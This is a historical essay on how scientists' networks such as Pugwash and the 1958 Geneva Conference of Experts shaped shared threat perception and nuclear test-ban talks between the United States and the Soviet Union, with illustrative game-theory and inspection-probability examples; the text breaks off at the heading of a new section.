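# Scientists' networks and shared threat perception between rival states, from Pugwash to the AI dialogues

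## Scientists' networks, shared threat perception and elite solidarity

Since 1957, scientists from rival states have met outside official channels to work out which weapons and technologies endanger both sides, and have taken their conclusions home to their governments. The best-known series, the Pugwash Conferences, brought American and Soviet scientists together during the nuclear arms race. Chinese nuclear scientists later joined similar exchanges, and Western and Chinese researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now hold their own. The hope is that leaders on both sides will come to share the experts' fear and hold back from a race that neither side can safely win. It is hard to say how often this has happened, partly because people use the words "shared" and "influence" loosely.

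A larger question is whether these networks could help restrain today's great powers, as a common outlook among rulers once helped to do in Europe. A concert is an informal arrangement by which great powers consult one another and restrain themselves to avoid war with one another. Jervis (1985), in *From Balance to Concert*, found three in modern history. The first ran from 1815 to 1854 and was strongest until 1822, and the other two followed the world wars and lasted about a year each, if they existed at all. Jervis argued that states in a concert pass up chances to exploit one another's temporary weakness because each expects the others to do likewise, whereas in an ordinary balance of power other states have to stop them. Elite solidarity is the sense among rulers and diplomats of rival states that they belong to one class with common interests and obligations. Jervis came close to the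 idea when he wrote that decision makers may develop such strong ties with their counterparts that each wants the others to stay in power. But he also held that concerts form only after a great war against a state that tried to dominate the rest. The war leaves the victors with a vivid sense of how destructive another would be, and the concert decays as the memory fades. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, objects that this account, which rests on the 19th-century case, appears to rule out building a concert to prevent a great-power war. Scientists' networks would have to do something of that kind, by making states fear a great war before one happens.

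### Three levels of shared belief

Threat perception is what leaders believe about a danger: what it is, how likely it is, who or what causes it, and what would reduce it. The perception is shared when leaders of rival states hold the same belief and each knows that the other does. This definition combines three things that often do not occur together.

Shared threat perception has three levels. At the first, each side believes in the danger, but may not know that the other does. Two leaders may both dread nuclear war, for example, while each thinks the other does not. At the second, each side knows that the other believes in the danger too. At the third, both agree on the remedy.

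It matters whether each side knows what the other believes, because a frightened leader who thinks his rival is unafraid has good reason to keep arming. Jervis made a related point about concerts. States that can see what others are doing, and understand why, are less likely to retaliate against an offence that never took place. If they also know that others understand them equally well, they worry less about being the target of such a mistake. He was writing about conduct and motives, but the same reasoning applies to technical dangers. He also argued that when each state knows the others think war too damaging, each can use the shared wish to avoid catastrophe to extract concessions. It is therefore not always safe for a leader to let his rival know that he is afraid.

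Governments that agree on the threat may still disagree on the remedy. One may answer the fear of attack with defences, and the other with limits on weapons. If neither can tell the other's defensive preparations from offensive ones, each will see the other's remedy as a new threat. Sometimes better knowledge even ends cooperation. In the talks on international commodity agreements, experts came to agree that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the effort to coordinate policy collapsed. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, cited the case as a warning that learning need not lead to coordination.

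### What makes a group of experts an epistemic community

The same article by Haas gives the standard definition of an epistemic community. It is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members share four things:

1. Values, or "principled beliefs", which give them a reason to act. For nuclear scientists this might be the conviction that preventing nuclear war matters more than national advantage.
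2. Causal beliefs about what produces the problem and what would relieve it, for instance that a particular weapon tempts its owner to strike first.
3. Tests of validity, meaning their own agreed criteria for weighing and accepting knowledge.
4. A common policy enterprise, such as limits on that weapon.

A protest movement shares values and a policy aim, but its members may disagree about how the danger arises or have no developed view of it. An interest group has a stake to defend. Under a test Haas proposed, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, but an interest group would not. He illustrated the difference with the debate over how many whales to kill, which involved three different kinds of group: scientists who studied whales, managers of the whaling industry and environmental lobbyists. Members of a scientific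 discipline share methods and causal ideas but not a political purpose. Physicists as a whole are a profession, and some built the weapons that others wanted to limit.

The withdrawal test is sound in principle but hard to apply to nuclear war. A physicist can calculate blast and fallout, and colleagues can check the sums, but nobody can run an experiment to show whether a given weapon makes a frightened government more likely to strike first. That claim is about how people behave, and a physicist's authority on it comes partly from his authority on physics. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, stresses that such experts lose their standing with decision makers if their policy goals seem to come from anything other than their knowledge. This is a standing weakness of scientists who campaign, and their opponents at home have every reason to exploit it.

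Cross also suggests that the more cohesive a community is, the more influence it will have. That is a hypothesis, and there is some evidence on the other side. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, described the American arms control experts, whose ideas spread from Washington to Moscow, as several factions with some common ground against their rivals. (Arms control means limits that make war less likely or less destructive, without abolishing the weapons.)

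The term "Track II" describes a kind of meeting rather than a group of people. Diplomats call official talks Track I, unofficial talks that officials attend Track 1.5, and unofficial talks among private persons Track II. Participants in a Track II meeting, such as retired generals, need not agree about anything. An epistemic community may do all its work through journals and government posts in one country, because Haas did not require its members to meet formally or to come from more than one state. A transnational network involves regular contact across borders, which Risse-Kappen (1995), in *Bringing transnational relations back in*, counted as transnational if at least one party does not act for a government. Pugwash is a transnational network and has held Track II meetings. Whether its members also formed an epistemic community, with the same causal beliefs on both sides of the Cold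 War, has to be established case by case.

### A two-state game

A simple game-theory example shows what such people could change. Two states must each decide whether to restrain a weapons programme or race. The table gives invented payoffs for one leader, whose rival faces the same choice.

| The leader's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race, seeing no shared danger | 5 | 2 |
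| Race, seeing the danger | 3 | 2 |

A leader who sees no shared danger does better by racing, whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, he gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If the rival races, he gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A rival who reasons the same way will also race, so both get 2, although both would have preferred the 4 they would get if both held back. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Reassuring the leader that the rival is peaceful does not help, because he still does better by racing when the rival holds back.

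Now suppose scientists convince him that the weapon endangers its owner too, so that racing alone is worth only 3. Let *p* be his estimate of the chance that the rival will restrain. Restraint is then worth 4*p*, because it yields 4 if the rival also restrains and nothing otherwise. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. For restraint to be better, 4*p* must be greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above 2/3. The dilemma has become what Jervis called the Stag Hunt in his 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. The name comes from Rousseau's story of men who will all eat well if they cooperate to trap a stag. Each prefers to cooperate if the others will, but cannot be sure that they will.

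The middle level of shared belief, that the rival also sees the danger, matters here. Suppose our leader thinks it 80% likely that his rival sees the danger, and 80% likely that a rival who sees it will show restraint. A rival who does not see it will race. The chance of restraint is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, just below the two-thirds threshold, so our leader races. Both leaders may be in this position at once, convinced of the danger but racing because they doubt each other.

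Scientists could therefore change the payoffs that a leader sees and raise *p*, the probability he gives to the rival's restraint. Haas wrote that leaders turn to epistemic communities for accounts of physical and social processes and their likely consequences, and he expressly set aside guesses about other governments' intentions. Such accounts can change the payoffs, and a national group of experts can provide them by itself. But they do little to raise *p*, which depends on somebody who knows the other side's advisers and can report that they are afraid too and that their leader listens to them. To raise *p*, a government needs a transnational network or an official channel that does the same job.

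The effect also depends on which payoff the scientists change. Suppose they persuade a leader that a race between the two states would be ruinous, worth −1 to each, but he still believes that a lead would be worth 5. He will give way if he expects the rival to race, since 0 is better than −1, but he will race if he expects the rival to restrain. This gives an advantage to the leader who seems more reckless. To produce restraint, scientists must persuade him that the weapon would harm even a state that had it alone. Inspections, which technical experts are needed to design, change a different payoff. If early notice of cheating raises the payoff of restraining alone from 0 to 1, the threshold in the Stag Hunt falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

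All this fits the conditions in Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, which holds that cooperation is more likely when a state would gain little by exploiting the other side and lose little by being exploited, when mutual cooperation is much better than mutual defection, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. The game treats a state as a single decision-maker with fixed payoffs, though real leaders answer to generals and finance ministers, and it allows only one move, though real rivals make many.

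### From the meeting room to policy

For scientists to have changed policy through shared threat perception, five things must have happened:

1. Scientists from the rival states agreed about the danger.
2. Their view reached leaders.
3. Leaders changed their minds.
4. The rival learned of the change.
5. Policy changed.

Conference statements are good evidence that the scientists agreed, but not for the later steps on the list. Showing that a view reached leaders requires naming the scientist who sat on an advisory committee, briefed a minister or drafted a background paper. Evidence that a leader changed his mind has to come from what he said or wrote in private before and after, since public speeches serve other purposes. Evidence of what the rival knew would come from records of negotiations and intelligence assessments. The whole sequence is less likely to hold than any single step. If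 each of the five steps succeeded four times in five, given the one before, all five would succeed about one time in three.

Haas gave reasons to expect that scientists would have trouble influencing the leaders of rival states. Leaders seek out experts when they are uncertain, often after a crisis or a shock. But experts have the most influence where leaders have no strong views of their own, and leaders usually have strong views about rivalry between great powers. Haas reported that earlier studies had found scientists' effect on American policy slight and short-lived, and that work on contacts between officials of different governments had found that these links weakened as an issue became politically important. He drew a similar lesson from a study of economists in the postwar settlement, who could agree only in areas removed from politics. Nuclear weapons are among the most political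 of issues. Haas concluded that the distribution of power strongly limits what any network of experts can achieve.

Haas said that the research needed to establish what would have happened without the scientists was simple in principle but painstaking in practice. Researchers would identify the community's members and their beliefs, trace whom the members advised and when, look for credible outcomes that their advice ruled out, and test other explanations of what the leaders did. He also wanted comparisons between countries where the community was active and those where it was not, and between the periods before and after it became active.

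These comparisons are hard to make for the nuclear powers because there were only two superpowers, and scientists were active in both. A leader could also get the same argument from a foreign newspaper, his own weapons designers or the rival's negotiators. Official bodies could provide what the unofficial meetings offered. Jervis cites the Standing Consultative Commission, a forum set up under the American and Soviet arms agreements, where confidential exchange of technical information settled a number of suspicions. Governments also let their scientists travel when relations are already improving, so a treaty that follows a run of good meetings may have the same cause as the meetings.

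The greatest difficulty in judging the scientists' influence is that a leader may have his own motives for agreeing with them. He may want to save money or be seen to sign an agreement, or he may have privately concluded that the weapon does not work. Haas noted that decision makers sometimes call in experts to justify a policy they have already chosen and to share the blame if it fails. Such a leader will repeat the scientists' argument word for word, leaving the same archival record as if they had persuaded him. The best evidence for telling the two cases apart would be a record of what he wanted before he met them, but secretive governments seldom release one. Much of the remaining testimony comes from the scientists, who have an interest in being credited with persuading him.

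## 1945 to 1957: the atomic scientists' warnings and the founding of Pugwash

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, tried to warn the leaders of the wartime alliance that the atomic bomb would set them against one another. In 1944 he urged first Churchill and then Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American and British bomb project before anyone used the weapon, and to open talks on controlling it while the three powers were still allies. Churchill was hostile. Roosevelt was friendlier when he met Bohr in August, but in September he and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians.

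Soviet spies were already obtaining atomic secrets. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, reported in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994) that intelligence from Britain and the United States guided the Soviet project during the war. Its scientists based their first bomb on a design from the spy Klaus Fuchs. The Soviet government therefore learned how to build the weapon but heard nothing of Bohr's case for controlling it jointly.

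In June 1945 a committee of scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, sent a report to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. The physicist James Franck chaired the committee, which was based in Chicago. According to *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Rotblat 2001), it asked the government not to use the bomb on civilians and called for international control of nuclear energy. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki two months later. Joseph Rotblat, who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found Pugwash, considered the report the first collective opinion by scientists on the political and ethical consequences of their discovery.

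According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, Stalin took the bombing as a move against the Soviet Union. Within two weeks of Hiroshima he had ordered a crash programme. He also became more stubborn in negotiations because he feared that any compromise would look like weakness. Talks at the United Nations on international control failed. If Soviet physicists had heard directly from the Chicago committee, they could have told Stalin that some of the bomb's builders wanted to give up the American monopoly, though he might not have believed them.

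Western scientists set up national bodies after the war but had no Soviet counterparts to talk to. Rotblat recalled that relations between Soviet and Western scientists hardly existed under Stalin, and da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov, in *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*, date the end of this isolation to the mid-1950s. Britain's Atomic Scientists' Association also faced obstacles at home. When Britain decided to build its own bomb, vice-presidents with ties to the establishment blocked almost any anti-nuclear statement by the association.

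### The hydrogen bomb and the fears of 1954

The hydrogen bomb frightened leaders who had no such contacts with the other side. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a device code-named Bravo in the Pacific. It had the force of 15 million tons of TNT, more than 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb and three times what its designers had predicted. Fallout covered 7,000 square miles and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of its crew died. Eisenhower had already received a troubling report on the first big American test, in 1952. Churchill read an account of that test and wrote to Eisenhower on 9 March 1954 that four or five such bombs would obliterate several million Londoners.

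Three days later Georgy Malenkov, the Soviet premier, said in an election speech that a new world war would mean "the end of world civilization". Time's *The Cold War*, published the following week, pointed out that this idea was new to Russians, whose leaders had always told them that such a war would destroy only the capitalist side.

That same month, four senior scientists in the secret Soviet bomb project described the danger in stronger terms. Abram Alikhanov, Isaak Kikoin, A.P. Vinogradov and the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, wrote a paper with help from V.A. Malyshev, the minister in charge. They wrote that defence against hydrogen bombs was practically impossible, that winds would spread radioactive material over the Earth, and that about a hundred such bombs could make life impossible everywhere. They wanted a complete ban on the military use of atomic energy. The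 paper stayed secret, so foreign colleagues could not check the calculation.

The physicists' finished paper could not have frightened Malenkov, according to the dates in Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok's reconstruction of the episode in the Wilson Center bulletin.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 1954 | The United States explodes Bravo |
| 11 March | News breaks that the test forced unplanned evacuations |
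| 12 March | Malenkov speaks of the end of civilisation |
| End of March | The physicists finish their paper, which mentions the fishing boat |
| 1 April | Malyshev sends it to Nikita Khrushchev, the Party leader, with copies to Malenkov and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov |
| After a Central Committee meeting in April | Malenkov retreats, saying that an atomic attack would bring about the collapse of capitalism |
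| January to February 1955 | Khrushchev and Molotov denounce the speech, and Malenkov loses the premiership |

Smirnov and Zubok conjecture that Malyshev or Kurchatov probably told Malenkov the substance beforehand, but the news from the Pacific could have alarmed the premier and the physicists independently. Either way, the fear arose inside the Soviet state without any meeting between Soviet and Western scientists.

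Malenkov's retreat shows how hard it was for a Soviet leader to admit this fear. If everyone would die, the promised victory of socialism made no sense. Molotov asked why, in that case, they should build socialism, and said it would be better "to supply everyone with coffins now". Khrushchev called Malenkov's remark theoretically mistaken and politically harmful. Presumably one or both of them also stopped the publication of the physicists' paper. Yet within months of Malenkov's fall, Khrushchev was showing the same fear. Smirnov and Zubok could not say whether he had objected out of conviction or to bring down a rival. I suspect the rivalry explains more, given how quickly he reversed himself, but the minutes of the April meeting were still closed when they wrote.

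American and Soviet leaders discussed their fears of nuclear war in person at the Geneva summit of July 1955. Eisenhower told the Soviet defence minister, Marshal Zhukov, that even scientists did not know what would happen if 200 hydrogen bombs exploded in a month. Zhukov replied that he favoured abolishing the weapons. Khrushchev later recalled going home encouraged because he realised that the other side probably feared the Soviet Union as much as he feared them. Holloway concludes that by the mid-1950s each nuclear power's leaders understood that nuclear war was unacceptable and knew that the others understood it too. Some of his evidence comes from memoirs, which tend to be self-serving, but Khrushchev told an American official much the same thing in April 1956.

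If Holloway is right, the first two levels of shared threat perception existed before Pugwash. Leaders on both sides feared nuclear war and knew that their rivals feared it too. They had learned this from weapons tests, their own advisers and an official summit.

Shared fear did not make the two sides agree on a remedy, and their arsenals kept growing. Knowing that the other side was afraid could even encourage a government to threaten it. In November 1956, during the Suez crisis, Moscow reminded Britain and France that Soviet rockets could reach them. Khrushchev's colleague Anastas Mikoyan later boasted that the warning had decided the fate of Egypt. Scientists from the two blocs could still contribute some agreement about which limits would make both sides safer.

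### From the Manifesto to Pugwash

The Bravo test also led to the first conference. Rotblat studied the fallout on the *Lucky Dragon* and deduced that the bomb had three stages, the last of which was a fission stage that produced far more radioactive fallout than the American authorities admitted. He told the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who broadcast a warning on the BBC in December 1954 and then drafted a statement for eminent scientists to sign. Albert Einstein signed it shortly before he died.

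Russell read out the statement, now known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, in London on 9 July 1955, shortly before the Geneva summit. He and the other signatories wrote as members of a species "whose continued existence is in doubt", and asked scientists to meet and discuss how to avert the danger. Russell, a firm anti-communist, had wanted signatories from both left and right. One of the eleven who signed was the French physicist and communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had a large part in the idea. Leopold Infeld of Poland was the only signatory from a communist country, and no Soviet scientist signed.

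The organisers planned to meet in New Delhi in December 1956, but Russell called it off after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. They then turned to Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland industrialist who had offered in 1955 to pay for a conference at Pugwash, his birthplace in Nova Scotia. Eaton paid for travel, board and lodging, and the scientists met in Pugwash in July 1957.

The official count was 22 participants from ten countries, including four from the Soviet Union and one from China. With Rotblat's and Russell's agreement, the organisers left a 23rd participant, the left-wing Australian physicist Eric Burhop, out of the count so that the meeting would look more centrist. About 70% of the 22 were physicists, and several had worked on the Manhattan Project. The 22 also included a Harvard lawyer and a psychiatrist, although the founders liked to present the meeting as one for natural scientists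 only.

Rotblat and Rabinowitch, a biophysicist who had written most of the Franck Report, had drawn up an agenda of three subjects: the hazards of nuclear energy in war and peace, international control, and the responsibility of scientists. The organisers thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement, but it ended with a joint statement calling for an end to the arms race and a system of arms control that included a suspension of bomb tests. The participants also declared that the world must eliminate war itself, since limits on weapons would not be enough.

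Rotblat attributed the participants' agreement to the scientific habit of judging a problem by the facts and to the trust that came from knowing one another's research. This is plausible for radiation, where both sides could check the same calculations, but less convincing for war, where they agreed mainly on a distant aim that few decent people would oppose. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, call the idea that scientists could suspend their national loyalties a myth, but one the project needed. They found posturing along national and bloc lines at every stage. The Soviet participants did not at first accept the American view that the two sides should keep enough weapons to deter each other. By Haas's test, the Pugwash scientists of 1957 shared values and some causal beliefs but did not yet have a developed common policy.

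Pugwash was loosely organized, with no written constitution and no formal members. Participants came by invitation, spoke only for themselves and met without the press. A committee of five ran it: Russell, Rotblat and the physicist Cecil Powell from Britain, Rabinowitch from the United States and Dmitri Skobeltsyn from the Soviet Union.

The Pugwash organisers soon had to decide what the meetings were for. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had served on the Franck committee with Rabinowitch, wanted small gatherings on immediate political problems, aimed at governments. Rabinowitch preferred somewhat larger ones in which scientists would clarify their own thinking. After two days of argument in December 1957, the committee agreed to hold both kinds, and to hold big public meetings only rarely. The organisers were looking for receptive officials, so they did not need the publicity that a mass movement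 would have required.

### Cyrus Eaton's part

Historians working in Eaton's papers have found that he had his own plan, although the scientists' later published account described him as a host who had paid some bills. In December 1954, before the Manifesto, he announced that he would turn his house at Pugwash into a "Thinkers' Lodge" where intellectuals could discuss the world's problems across political divides. He hosted three conferences there in 1955 and 1956, and guests at the third, in August 1956, included people from China, the Soviet Union, Iraq and Israel. They talked behind closed doors, spoke for themselves and spent the rest of their time walking, boating and playing croquet. The scientists' 1957 meeting followed much the same pattern, and Eaton saw it as one in a series.

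Cyrus Eaton paid for the first three scientists' conferences in full and helped with two more. But he wanted the scientists to admit humanists and other intellectuals, and to speak out for peace with Moscow. He attacked American foreign policy in public and in 1958 compared the FBI to the Gestapo on television. In 1959 he asked the committee to endorse Khrushchev's call for general disarmament. Rabinowitch answered that Pugwash could bring scientists together only if it avoided statements that seemed to favour one side.

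The association with Eaton was also costing the organisers money. The Ford Foundation declined to fund Pugwash, partly because it thought the organisation too political. In June 1960, shortly after news that Eaton would receive the Soviet Union's Lenin Prize, the committee decided to correct the impression that he was the founder by "writing a true history of Pugwash". The final break came that September. Sachse's *Patronage Impossible* identifies the trigger as a press report in which Eaton spoke of "his" conference and said that it would meet in Moscow because the State Department had refused to admit Chinese physicists. The American organisers wrote to the newspapers that he would be only a guest from then on. Rotblat's official history of 1962 traced Pugwash back to the atomic scientists' movement alone.

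The Soviet committee members had argued for gentler treatment of Eaton. Skobeltsyn observed that if Eaton distorted the truth, so did the committee when it described every meeting as a conference of scientists. He had a point, since the founders needed Western officials to think that their views came from knowledge and were willing to edit the record to give that impression. This matters for judging later claims, because much of Pugwash's early history comes from Rotblat.

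### Who controlled the participants

Soviet delegates could not go abroad without the Party's approval. Rotblat admitted that there was no freedom of movement behind the Iron Curtain, but insisted that the delegates were not afraid to speak their minds and that the Soviet Academy of Sciences used its influence to send its best people. The delegates included Igor Tamm, Lev Artsimovich and Vinogradov, all of whom had worked on the Soviet bomb project. Vinogradov had also written the secret paper of 1954 with three others, so he had warned his own leaders of the danger before he discussed it with Americans.

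Control was tighter in Czechoslovakia. According to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of new research on Pugwash, Party and Soviet control ruled out independent participation from there. In practice, such delegates were largely unable to follow the rule that everyone spoke only for himself.

Many in the West concluded that Pugwash was a propaganda tool. Soviet leaders were calling for nuclear disarmament while building up their own arsenal, and it helped them that a conference of famous scientists wanted disarmament too. In May 1961 the Internal Security Subcommittee of the US Senate published a staff study claiming that communists had exploited the conferences. The study dealt mostly with Eaton and Russell, and less with the scientists. Soviet hardliners complained that Pugwash served Western imperialism.

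Some evidence supports the Western charge. In 1960 the Soviet government planned a world disarmament congress in Moscow, and Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, formally asked Pugwash to send delegates. Rotblat objected that taking part would discredit Pugwash in the West, and the committee declined. By Rotblat's account, Topchiev then took him aside and thanked him warmly for defeating the proposal. Rotblat is the only source for this story, which reflects well on him. If it is true, Topchiev made the request under instruction but hoped it would fail, because he wanted Pugwash to remain a credible channel.

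Andrei Sakharov's warning about radiation from nuclear explosions was sincere, but it was also useful to Khrushchev as propaganda. In 1957 Kurchatov suggested that Sakharov, one of the designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, write about the effects of bombs that their makers called clean. Sakharov estimated that the radiation from each megaton exploded in the atmosphere might claim up to 10,000 victims over several thousand years. Khrushchev personally approved his articles in 1958, and Soviet journals published a popular version for foreign readers.

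Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, note that critics have treated arms control scientists as unwitting Soviet assets. They reply that Soviet attempts to influence such debates are well documented, but that the effect on policy is far from clear. The scientists' own claims of influence are also uncertain, because the meetings were private and many of the relevant papers are still secret.

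On the more favourable reading, Pugwash put each side in contact with people who had access to the other's leaders. The official trust that gave delegates this access also limited what they could say. But a trusted academician who kept close to the official position could still take an argument home to people who made decisions, whereas no minister would have asked an outspoken dissident what he had heard from foreigners.

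Suppose, for illustration, that the dissident is candid 90% of the time and gets a hearing at home 10% of the time, while the academician is candid 50% of the time and gets a hearing 80% of the time. The chance of a frank exchange that reaches the leadership is then 9% for the dissident and 40% for the academician. But if the government controls the academician so tightly that he is candid only 10% of the time, his chance drops to 8%, slightly below the dissident's. Western scientists had to judge how freely each Soviet colleague could speak. A departure from the official line was worth noticing, because either the speaker was taking a risk or somebody in Moscow had allowed it.

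American scientists were freer than their Soviet colleagues, but some also had close ties to their government. Pugwash's leaders sought Western participants with establishment ties, both to counter charges of communist sympathies and to reach officials. At times members of the American delegation kept in close touch with the White House, which made foreign colleagues take them more seriously. By 1961, the year of the Senate study, senior scientific advisers to the Kennedy administration were taking part. But Evangelista and colleagues report that in the early 1960s the State Department forbade advisers to the government's new arms control agency to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Rotblat wrote that once Western governments had decided the channel was genuine, they tried to use it for their own purposes, just as Moscow had.

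## 1958 to 1963: test detection and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

By 1957 the American and Soviet governments were willing to discuss a ban on nuclear tests, which would stop the fallout and make new weapons harder to develop. They disagreed about how to detect cheating. The United States wanted a working control system before it signed anything, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first and argued that inspections without a ban would help American spies. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides work out what a control system could detect. A treaty now seemed to depend on a question of fact, and the founders of Pugwash believed that scientists could agree about facts when their governments could not.

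### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground explosion sends out several kinds of wave, which seismographs record as movements of the ground. Until 1963 the experts relied almost entirely on the fastest, the P-wave, which travels through the Earth much as sound travels through air. If enough stations record when the wave arrives, an analyst can work out where it started. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the experts used the P-wave. (A CTBT is a comprehensive test ban treaty, which covers underground tests too.)

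Detecting a seismic signal is easier than telling whether an explosion or an earthquake caused it. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should move up first. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations should move down first. In 1958 this "first motion" was the only way of distinguishing the two that both sides accepted.

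The test fails when the first movement is too weak to stand out from the ground's constant trembling. An analyst looking at a small explosion may then see only the larger swings that follow, which could equally come from an earthquake. Earthquakes also become roughly ten times more common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962), American and British experts agreed in March 1962 that existing Western stations could detect about 125 shallow events a year in the Soviet Union, down to magnitude 4.75 or slightly below. A proposed international network would detect about 1,000, down to magnitude 3.75.

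### The Conference of Experts

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The scientists came from eight countries, four on each side, and, unlike Pugwash participants, they represented their governments.

The two governments had different ideas of what the meeting was for. Eisenhower had written to Khrushchev that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Moscow took this to mean that a treaty would follow, and sent a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, with its scientists. Washington meant that the scientists would find out whether a treaty was feasible, and the State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

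Tests in the air and under the sea would be fairly easy to detect from their sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. Underground tests were harder, and the delegates had measurements from just one, the American Rainier shot of September 1957, which had the force of 1,700 tons of TNT, or 1.7 kilotons. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two young American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of events down to one kiloton. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. The rest would need inspection, and estimates of their number ranged from the Soviet figure of 20 a year to the American figure of 100.

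The conference recommended a system based on Penney's but did not settle who could order an inspection. The Western delegates wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, whereas the Soviet delegates wanted a control commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member state. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, quotes Rabinowitch's hope that scientists from all countries would now "find a common language" on such problems, but the agreement lasted less than five months.

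### How the agreement came apart

In October 1958, just before diplomats met to negotiate the treaty, the United States carried out the Hardtack II test series. Only two of its underground explosions, of 5 and 19 kilotons, gave data good enough to judge the control system. In January 1959 the Americans told Tsarapkin that the Geneva network would reliably identify explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, not 5. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, testified that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. The experts had estimated 20 to 100.

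Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then presented a theory of how to hide a test. An ordinary underground explosion permanently deforms the rock around it. If the bomb goes off in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back, and a much weaker wave travels outward. Latter calculated that this could reduce the signal by a factor of up to 300. At that factor, a 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, would look like a one-kiloton explosion. An American government panel thought a factor of ten was more realistic. Digging such a cavity was also difficult. A project to build one for a test of only 100 tons had spent more than $3.2 million by 1965 without starting construction.

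The scientists met again in November and December 1959 as Technical Working Group 2. Yevgeny Fedorov, the geophysicist who led the Soviet delegation, treated the 1958 report almost as a binding contract, and his colleagues attacked the new data. They said that the American seismographs did not match the agreed specification. They also wanted to leave out readings taken very roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from the explosion, where a layer deep in the Earth weakens the waves. The Americans insisted on using every reading.

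Each choice led to a different formula for the magnitude *M* of an explosion of *Y* kilotons:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons and increasingly different ones at lower yields. At one kiloton, log *Y* is zero, so the magnitudes are 3.65 and 4.2. Because of this difference of about half a unit, the lower magnitude implies roughly three and a half times as many earthquakes that could be confused with the explosion. The Americans therefore estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were at least as strong as a one-kiloton test. The Soviet scientists first said 7,400 and later 3,000.

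Barth found that the scientists divided along national lines on almost every unresolved question. No Soviet delegate defended the American seismograph, and no American criticised it. The data were scarce enough for honest people to read them differently, so obedience to orders does not fully explain the split. Hans Bethe, a prominent American supporter of a test ban, argued for Latter's theory even though it damaged his cause. After several meetings the Soviet delegates conceded it was valid in principle, but said nobody had shown it would work in practice. The group could not agree on a joint statement and attached three national statements to its report. In Haas's terms, the scientists lacked shared tests of validity, because they could not agree on which readings to count.

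Later evidence favoured the Soviet side on how many earthquakes could be mistaken for tests. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 of the doubtful earthquakes would be in the Soviet Union and China, but by the early 1970s it was clear that the true figure was about zero. However, the Soviet rules for inspection would have let some tests escape it. In 1960 Tsarapkin had proposed a rule that would have ruled out inspecting any event more than 60 kilometres deep. When the Americans exploded a bomb about 350 metres underground in New Mexico in 1961, the seismic data put its depth at about 130 kilometres.

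### What an inspection was worth

The number of inspections needed depended on how many events the stations left unidentified. In an invented example, a network leaves 100 events a year unidentified, one of them a secret test. Inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit the right site. Seven inspections would have a 7% chance of catching the test, and three would have a 3% chance. If better stations cut the unidentified events to 20, the chances would rise to 35% and 15%. A state developing a weapon would probably need several tests, so the table also shows the chance of catching at least one of five.

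| Unidentified events | Inspections | One secret test | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 100 | 7 | 7% | 31% |
| 20 | 3 | 15% | 60% |
| 20 | 7 | 35% | 92% |

Three inspections with the better stations are more likely to catch a secret test than seven with the worse ones. Real inspectors might do better than these odds by going first to the most suspicious events, or worse if the cheating state had hidden the site well.

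The actual estimates of unidentified seismic events in the Soviet Union were also falling. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75 and to inspect about 30% of the unidentified events, which it expected to mean 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. By August 1962 its own research suggested that only 10 to 15 such events would occur there each year, so the same percentage would mean three to five inspections. This slightly understates the number Washington would have wanted, because by then it also sought to ban smaller explosions, which many more earthquakes resemble. Still, a Soviet scientist who knew the figures had some reason to think that the Americans might settle for three.

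### The black boxes

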